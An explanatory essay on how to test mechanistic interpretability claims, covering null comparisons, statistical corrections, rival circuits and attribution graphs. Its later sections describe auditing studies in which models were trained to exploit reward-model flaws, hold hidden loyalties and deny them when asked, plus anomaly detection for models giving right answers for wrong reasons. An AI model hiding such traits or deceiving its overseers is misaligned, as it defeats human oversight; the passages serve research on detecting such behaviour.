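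In animals, researchers can also watch what happens after the intervention. If a deficit disappears without practice, it may have been an off-target effect, or another part of the brain may have taken over. To tell which, researchers need to record how the brain changes during recovery, which can take months. A trained language model's weights do not change between runs, so the damage from an ablation stays the same over time. Its self-repair happens within a single run, and researchers would have to train the damaged model further to study a slower recovery.

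### Near-decomposability

These remedies take a lot of work because every part might depend on every other. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon explained that researchers can safely study a system in pieces if it is nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each group interact strongly and the groups interact only weakly.

Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every minute, while a difference between rooms halves every day. After ten minutes, the difference between the cubicles is a thousandth of what it was at the start, but the difference between the rooms has shrunk by half a per cent. An engineer can study one room for ten minutes without considering the others. Over a week she has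 to account for the other rooms, but needs only their average temperatures.

The choice of parts therefore matters as much as the system. Engineers can understand a microprocessor by studying groups of transistors that work closely together, such as adders and registers. Jonas and Kording instead removed single transistors, which are too small to have a recognisable role of their own.

It is less clear which groups to study in a language model. McGrath and colleagues call its layers relatively loosely coupled, because ablating one attention layer left the direct effects of most later attention layers almost unchanged. They caution, however, that later layers may still use information from the ablated layer in ways that direct effects do not capture. The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found suggest that neighbouring layers, at least, should be studied together. When groups interact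 strongly, researchers need a composition law for their combined behaviour, which separate ablations cannot provide.

### Whether causes can be changed one at a time

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can change one cause in a complex system without changing how the others work. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argued in 1999 that the equations in a causal model should describe separate mechanisms, so that an intervention can disrupt one without changing the others. They called this property modularity.

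Nancy Cartwright objected that many systems are not modular. In a carburettor, for example, the shape of one chamber can affect several of the relations between fuel, air and flow, so an engineer who reshapes it to change one relation will change others. Sandra Mitchell argued that gene networks may also not be modular, because they may reorganise when a researcher knocks out a gene.

Whether a model of the zebrafish is modular depends on what it includes. A model that treats the amount of Emilin3a as fixed is not modular, because disabling egfl7 changes that amount. Adding an equation for how defective RNA raises Emilin3a could make the model modular. The equation helps explain the results, but geneticists could not have written it before they discovered the response.

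Replacing one activation in a neural network never changes the formulas for computing later parts' outputs. The network is modular in this sense, yet it still has backup heads. The example with two equal signals is also modular, because removing A does not change the rule that the output is the larger signal. Modularity therefore does not make single removals reliable when the parts interact strongly.

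Cartwright's objection applies more directly to claims about what a whole attention head does. If a head performs several jobs, ablating it stops all of them, and the researcher cannot tell which one the behaviour depended on. She can try to change only the part of the head's output that carries one signal, but she then has to show that its other jobs are unaffected.

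## Comparing an explanation with chance and with its rivals

To interpret an explanation's faithfulness score, a researcher needs to know what wrong explanations typically score. A faithfulness of 90 per cent is impressive if they typically score 20 per cent, but not if they typically score 88.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed what can happen when a result isn't properly compared with chance. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. By the standards common at the time, some spots in its brain seemed to respond.

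A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If the test gives a false alarm in one voxel out of 1,000, about 130 voxels will appear active even if none are. Researchers can prevent this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, they would count a voxel as active only if chance alone would produce its result less than about 4 times in 10 million (0.05/130,000).

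### Untrained networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe similar artefacts in research on neural networks. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from the model's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and it did better than guessing.

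Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because the probe has probably found a real pattern. Even random calculations turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations for "dreadful" go with negative reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network had learned about sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 20 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network identified sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, so the comparison eliminated that finding. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, those on the middle layers of the trained network did better than those on the copies. In another model, the final layers predicted the latitude and longitude of places better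 than layers with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into candidate features. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is the direction of one feature and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the z's are zero on any given input. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature from examples, then test whether it can use the description to recognise where the feature is active.

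*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters with others trained on versions of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise at each occurrence. This suggests that the descriptions depend on a consistent link between words and activations, which a random network preserves.

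A different measure did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in random models they mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe but reveals little about what a network has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they fixed the part that determines when each feature is active, and in a third they let the directions turn by at most 37 degrees from a random start. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

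| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features rather than some arbitrary alternative, which Lin and Liu list as an assumption behind these tools.

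This doesn't imply that every feature is an artefact. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess-playing transformers where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests another way of finding features. When three language models were given random weights, two had no features above the paper's threshold, and the third had 11 of a possible 175.

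### How to run a null test

A null test compares a candidate explanation with cases in which the claim is false or has no special support. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the comparison.
2. Choose the score and the threshold before seeing any results.
3. Draw many cases from the comparison and score each in the same way as the candidate.
4. Count how many do at least as well as the candidate.
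5. Correct for the number of candidates tried.

Different comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Random circuits of equal size | Whether these parts reproduce the behaviour better than arbitrary parts |
| The same network with untrained weights | Whether training produced what the method found |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the activations carry any information about the labels |

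The probe on the untrained BERT would probably pass a test with shuffled labels, because the words in the film reviews do indicate whether a review is positive. It fails only as support for the claim that training produced the pattern. *Interpretability As A Science* makes the same point with apples, which may contain a lot of vitamin C compared with all foods but not with other fruit.

Suppose a researcher has one candidate circuit and draws 1,000 random circuits of the same size. She finds that 38 of them do at least as well as hers. The p-value, the probability of a result this good if her circuit were just another random draw, is

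p = (1 + k) / (B + 1) = 39/1,001 ≈ 0.04

where B is the number of random circuits and k is how many matched or beat the candidate. She adds 1 to both numbers because the candidate itself counts as one of the draws. If it is no different from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, so its chance of ranking in the top 39 is 39/1,001. This isn't the probability that her explanation is wrong.

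With a threshold of 0.05, the circuit passes. But if the researcher had tried 20 circuits and reported the best, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the circuit would fail. Without the correction, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent, worthless circuits would pass.

The number of random cases limits how strong the result can be. Even if none of the 1,000 random circuits matched the candidate, p would be 1/1,001. After trying 100 candidates, she would need p to be at most 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 random circuits. Méloux and colleagues' comparison used only 20 untrained copies of BERT, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a layer failed if even one copy matched it.

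*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. A proposed circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 scored at least as well, so p is 9/201, or about 0.045. The random sets averaged 0.869, and several scored above 0.93. The circuit is better than most sets, but many others can evidently classify well too. Since the network has only 16 heads, researchers could test all 8,008 sets of six to find the circuit's exact rank.

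Automatic search methods make it hard to count the candidates, because one search may consider thousands of circuits. A researcher can instead repeat the whole search on each untrained copy and compare the best results, so that every copy has the same opportunity to score well by luck. She should still calculate the final scores on prompts that the search did not use.

### Testing six published circuits

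*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied tests of this kind to six circuits. Two belonged to compiled transformers like those Miller and colleagues studied, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers.

The first three tests are strict. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full network to each do better on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The independence test requires the network's score with the circuit removed to be unrelated to the full network's score. The minimality test requires every connection in the circuit to matter. It adds a random path to the circuit and compares the effect of removing a real connection with that of removing one from the added path. Because this test is repeated for many connections, it uses the Bonferroni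 correction.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits for years and for indirect objects came from GPT-2 small, and the other two that researchers had discovered came from much smaller networks. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the years circuit and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

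A more lenient test checked whether each circuit was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. To pass with 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. Both GPT-2 circuits had failed every strict test, but they passed this one even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the network's connections, so they were far from random.

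Removing the circuits gave a less useful comparison. When activations from altered prompts replaced the original ones, removing all of GPT-2's connections did less damage than removing only the proposed circuit. This odd result did not occur when zeros were used instead. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

The strict tests for equivalence and independence treat the ideal claim as true until the data contradict it, so a bad circuit can pass if the researcher uses too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

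### Looking early and changing course

Researchers often check a test while it is running and stop once the result looks good. With the usual threshold of 0.05, checking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false success from 5 to about 14 per cent. Researchers may also start testing more of the cases where an explanation has failed, which makes a simple average of the results misleading.

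*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes a method that lets a researcher look at her results whenever she likes and stop testing for any reason. She first states which score she is averaging, over which inputs and which interventions. She then calculates a confidence sequence, an interval for the true average that she updates after every test. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, all of the intervals contain the true average, regardless of when she looks or stops.

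The simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, gives the interval after n tests as

average ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total permitted chance of error, such as 0.05, and δₙ is the part of it assigned to the nth look at the results. The parts add up to δ however long testing continues. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that permits only one look, at the end.

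Asiaee gets narrower intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed average m. After each test, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score is known. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever grows to 20 times its starting value is at most 5 per cent. The researcher can therefore reject m if this happens. Suppose m is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and every score is 1. The capital grows by 5 per cent per test and passes 20 after 62 tests.

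Asiaee tested circuits for indirect object identification by restoring their heads' normal activations while GPT-2 small processed an altered prompt. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97 per cent of the behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90 per cent, while the simpler formula needed 1,875.

If a researcher changes the mix of interventions during testing, she must weight the results to recover the average for the original plan. Suppose 10 per cent of the planned interventions are of a type on which the explanation always scores 0, and it always scores 1 on the rest. The true average is 0.9. After noticing the failures, she makes this type 40 per cent of her tests, and her simple average falls to 0.6. To correct this, she multiplies each result by its type's share of the plan and divides by that type's share of her tests. The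 failing type gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the rest get 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her average is again 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. She may use earlier results to choose the next intervention, but must choose it before seeing its score. This approach suits a search for failures, but in one of Asiaee's experiments it doubled the number of tests needed to confirm that a score was high.

The guarantee covers only the average the researcher declared. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of an image classifier and swapped activations in the rest. The smaller network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures can be correct, but a researcher who reports only the first has reported only the easier test. A researcher who tests several circuits also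 has to divide the permitted error among them.

The guarantee also does not identify a unique circuit, since circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all reached the 90 per cent mark within 118 tests. Asiaee stresses that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish that an explanation describes the true causal structure.

### Rivals that all pass

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the possible evidence can single out one value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests for explanations of neural networks can single out one explanation. They used networks so small that they could check an enormous number of candidate explanations.

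Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It calculates "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in different ways, such as:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

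They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, that passed every interchange intervention, the swapping test from causal abstraction. These mappings only assigned ranges of activations to 0 and 1, unlike the complicated mappings that make almost any algorithm fit.

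Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations.

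These counts cannot be extrapolated to language models. A network with two binary inputs has only four basic cases, apart from small amounts of noise, so the tests have few ways to separate rival explanations. Many of the explanations also differ only in where they place the same operation. But the problem also occurs in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers have even one valid circuit, it can continue into any of these. Passing the tests therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, and anyone who thinks it does in large models has to explain what makes those models different.

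*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares methods of finding the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Three related methods found circuits that fully restored the behaviour in a patching test, though they contained only 60 to 67 per cent of the attention heads in the known circuit. But when the rest of the network was set to zero in a second test, the circuits scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22.

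*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines how much the answer depends on reasonable choices in the analysis. For discovered circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs of analyses disagreed about which group of layers was most important, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits, so the methods had found some real structure. When the study combined circuits of all sizes, the discovered ones misleadingly seemed less consistent than the random ones. This happened because random circuits with more than 1,000 connections always touched every part of the network, so they all led to the same claim.

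Two rival explanations can both be partly right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that each explanation was partly correct, and that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed. A network can also use several mechanisms at once. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on a 7-billion-parameter model found several parallel pathways that all wrote the answer during step-by-step reasoning.

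### Adding criteria, accepting several explanations, or asking for predictions

Researchers could choose among rival explanations by preferring the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one. They also doubted that one extra part is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They thought it more promising to require a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out.

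*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes that a set of features should be such that following any of them through the next layer gives a combination of features in the same set. The aim is to find structure that depends on the model rather than on the method used to find it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests the more modest question of whether different methods find equivalent features. Researchers can answer this without knowing the true features, though methods that share a bias could agree on the wrong ones.

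Another response is to accept several explanations, which is harmless if they describe the same thing in more or less detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations can't be unique unless researchers fix the level of detail, since even the circuit counts as a trivial interpretation of itself. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) discusses a related reply about scientific theories, that supposed rivals are sometimes one theory in two formulations. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions that make the same predictions.

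This reply does not apply to all the rival explanations of the small networks. If one explanation places "A or B" in the first neuron and another places it in the second, they differ about what each neuron does. Both could be right if the network performs the operation twice, but a researcher has to show that it does.

A third response is to stop asking for the one true explanation and require only useful predictions. An engineer who wants to prevent an error may not care which of two circuits is correct if both lead her to a change that works. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues develop this idea by treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions about the network. Once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanations do best is an objective matter. Several may still tie, and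 they may lead to different answers to a question outside the set. If an engineer chooses a circuit because it predicts errors in English text, it may not predict errors in French.

In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan gives a reason not to treat every tie between theories as final. He argues that philosophers who think evidence can never settle a choice between theories often confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Descartes' evil demon, who could produce all of a person's experiences in a world without rocks or trees. Logic doesn't exclude the demon, but that alone doesn't make believing in it as reasonable as believing in rocks and trees.

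The rivals that Méloux and colleagues found are less far-fetched than a demon, because they are the kinds of explanation researchers publish. Laudan's distinction still matters, since explanations that tie on one score may still differ on other evidence. The three circuits in *CircuitKIT* had identical patching scores, but nobody who saw their zero-ablation results would consider them equally good. A researcher who prefers one explanation to its rivals should therefore name the evidence that separates them. If there is none yet, she can report what the remaining explanations have in common and look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

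## Checking an explanation under new conditions

An explanation can outperform random circuits and every known rival on the inputs tested, and still fail on other inputs because the network processes them differently. Suppose a network decides whether a number is even, and researchers find a circuit that reads the last digit. Ablating the circuit ruins the network's answers on every number they test, but they test only numbers written in figures. When the input is "forty-two", other parts of the network may recognise the word and produce the answer. The researchers could not have noticed those parts because they were inactive during the tests.

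*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) mentions several similar failures in language models. After researchers edit a fact stored in a model, the old answer can return when someone rephrases the question. Probes can lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper argues that researchers could foresee many such failures if they stated which of three kinds of claim their evidence supports.

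### Association, intervention and what would have happened

The three kinds of claim come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. Let y stand for whether the model refuses and h for the activations of one layer. An association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y), so knowing the activations helps predict a refusal. A claim about an intervention concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal after a researcher sets the activations to h′. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular prompt, which it in fact answered, if its activations had been different.

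| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This layer's activations differ between refused and answered prompts | Recorded activations and answers | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Replacing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Runs with the replacement on a stated set of prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on other prompts |
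| On this prompt, this change would have made the model refuse | An account of what else would have stayed the same | Whether the change works on any other prompt |

An average effect doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular prompt. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 prompts before an intervention and 60 after it. The intervention may have turned 40 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 original refusals into answers.

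A researcher can run the same prompt through a language model twice with one change, which a doctor can never do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues' view that most counterfactual claims about language models are unverifiable at present therefore seems too pessimistic for a single prompt. But the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. For example, removing the name movers from GPT-2 small does less damage if she lets the backup heads respond than if she holds them at their normal outputs. Both results show what would have happened without the name movers, but under different assumptions about the backup heads.

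Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than they have shown. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence, for example when a paper called a set of parts "the circuit" after showing only that patching it had an effect. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it measures ambiguous wording as much as false conclusions.

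Even a well-supported claim about an intervention covers only the prompts tested. To extend it, a researcher needs a reason to think that the conditions the effect depends on also hold for other prompts. If all the angry reviews in her test are about hotels and all the happy ones are about films, she needs angry film reviews and happy hotel reviews to find out whether a feature tracks the mood or the topic.

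### Recording what an explanation leaves out

Recording what an explanation doesn't cover helps a researcher judge where it may fail. The AI company Anthropic included such a record in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a language model takes to produce one token of its answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make them.

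They first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of millions of features of which only a few are active at a time. Running with this substitute, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers then add whatever the features failed to reproduce:

MLP output = contributions of the features + error

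Each error becomes an error node in the graph. It sends signals to later nodes but receives none, because nobody knows what produced it. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, and hold them fixed. With these adjustments, the substitute's output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes are defined to make up any difference.

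With attention fixed, each feature's input is the sum of the signals it receives. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capital cities and 1 from an error node, the features account for five-sixths of its input. The completeness score is the average of these shares over the whole graph, weighted by each node's influence.

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as unexplained too. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

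| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The score doesn't account for everything missing from the graph. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why an induction head attended to it. The graphs also omit inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found features that make the model decline to answer, and these are inactive when it recognises a name. To explain why a model invents facts about someone, a researcher may need to know what suppressed those features.

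Error nodes matter most on unusual inputs. The researchers scrambled the spelling in a request for malicious software and gave it to a model. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also describes error nodes as substantially influential, especially on complex or rare prompts. A graph's completeness on familiar prompts is therefore a poor guide to its completeness on new ones.

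### Testing attribution graphs by intervention

Because a graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked theirs against the original, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They had grouped and labelled the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

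Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first. Across many pairs of features, the rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same change in the substitute and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over later layers.

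These checks are less strict than they may seem. The researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often set features to the negative of their normal activation, a value the features never take on their own. They also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

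Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement rather than a measured success rate, and they published examples from the successful quarter. Even for those prompts, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. For instance, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the substitute may have lacked the features for it.

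### Making predictions in advance

An explanation formed after seeing a result can fit that result by accident. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by combining the last digits, 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model's answer was 91.

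To test an explanation by prediction, a researcher can:

1. Choose the kind of new input, and the rule for drawing examples, before looking at any answers.
2. Write down what the explanation predicts for each input.
3. Ask a second forecaster, who has seen only the model's past behaviour, to predict the same cases.
4. Run the model and count both forecasters' mistakes, including cases where the explanation makes no clear prediction.

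Suppose there are 200 new inputs. Both forecasters are right on 140 and both are wrong on 36. Only the forecaster with the explanation is right on 18, and only the other is right on 6, so they score 79 and 73 per cent respectively. If the explanation were useless, each of the 24 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the forecaster with the explanation would have about a 1 per cent chance of being right on at least 18 of them. The explanation has helped, but the forecaster who had it still made 42 mistakes. If most of those mistakes involve one kind of input, the researcher has probably found where the explanation stops applying.

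An explanation that fails on 3 per cent of inputs still has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 100 inputs drawn at random. The test also gives no information about kinds of input that the researcher didn't sample.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on thousands of surprising behaviours, mostly from real conversations. In one, the language model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers. The function had inputs named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

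A forecaster, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. The researchers counted a change of at least 50 percentage points as a yes and one of at most 15 as a no, and left out the cases in between. Other versions of the forecaster could also use one of three tools for reading activations:

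- sparse autoencoders, with a description of each active feature
- activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations
- natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description from which another model can approximately reconstruct it.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either model under study or for forecasters from any of the three companies. The tools changed some forecasts, but they misled the forecaster about as often as they helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant words in the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that mattered, those from the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link between the two only 0.6 per cent of the time. The forecaster needed to know the effect of an edit but had only an association between the words and the behaviour.

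Karvonen and colleagues did not let the forecasters intervene on the model, because changing the prompt would have revealed the answer. Their result therefore doesn't cover circuits, which a researcher could establish on old prompts and then use to predict the model's behavior on new ones. Nobody knows how high a score was possible, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

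The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when it was given only the conversation. But two models trained on data about each other predicted as accurately as the models trained on data about themselves, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

### Searching for a planted trait

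In an auditing study, researchers give a model a hidden trait and ask others to find it, so they know the right answer in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Three of four teams discovered this aim. Those three could examine the model's activations and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The comparison doesn't show how much examining the activations contributed, because searching the training data also helped.

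In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to AI agents. Agents with natural-language autoencoders found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without them, and some succeeded without the training data. But the autoencoders' descriptions can include false details, such as the name of a king whom a text about a royal dynasty never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other methods.

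*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of such tests. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 models, which deny the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then searched for it with different sets of tools. The most effective sets used other models to write varied prompts for the model being tested, which requires no access to its activations. Success also depended heavily on the training method. The agent found the behaviour more easily in models that had learned it from invented documents than in models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

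Karvonen and colleagues suggest why internal tools helped to find planted traits but not to predict natural behaviour. A model trained to keep a word secret may have that word active at the start of its reply even though nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In the Gemma example, the cause was two ordinary words in the prompt, and the hard part was knowing that they mattered more than the rest. A tool's success at finding planted traits is therefore weak evidence that it can explain natural behaviour.

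### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Predictions about outputs can't reveal every change of mechanism, because a network may give the expected answer for an unexpected reason. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 to address this problem. For example, a model might monitor a vault through a camera and report that a diamond is safe. Normally it does so because the diamond is there. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the model may give the same report for a different reason. The method tests whether the mechanism that explains the report on trusted inputs also explains it on a new input.

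Suppose that on trusted inputs the explained circuit alone produces between 85 and 95 per cent of the score for "safe". On a new input the full network scores 3.6 as usual, but the circuit alone scores 0.4, or 11 per cent. Other parts of the network must be producing most of the score, so the detector raises an alarm. Someone then has to check whether a thief or only different lighting caused the change.

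This last step could take a lot of work. If one input in 10,000 involves a thief and the detector raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the others, investigators will face about 100 false alarms for each real one. The detector also needs an explanation detailed enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. "The model recognises the diamond in the picture" is too general, because it would also cover the photograph.

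Researchers have so far mostly tested simpler detectors, which look for unusual activations without an explanation of what the activations do. In 2025, David Johnston and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI tried many of them on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* comes closer to using mechanisms. A classifier was trained to tell correct from incorrect steps of written reasoning by the structure of their attribution graphs, and it predicted errors well. But it learned from labelled mistakes, whereas an anomaly detector has to detect mechanisms it has no examples of. Detecting errors also differs from detecting unfamiliar mechanisms, because an unfamiliar mechanism can give a right answer and a familiar one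 can give a wrong answer. No one has yet shown that a detector can use an explanation of a large language model's normal behaviour to reliably flag new inputs where the explanation no longer applies.

### Judging explanations by practical results

Because complete explanations have proved so hard to obtain and test, some researchers now judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving safety problems directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposed measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for more important problems and can be tested on today's models.

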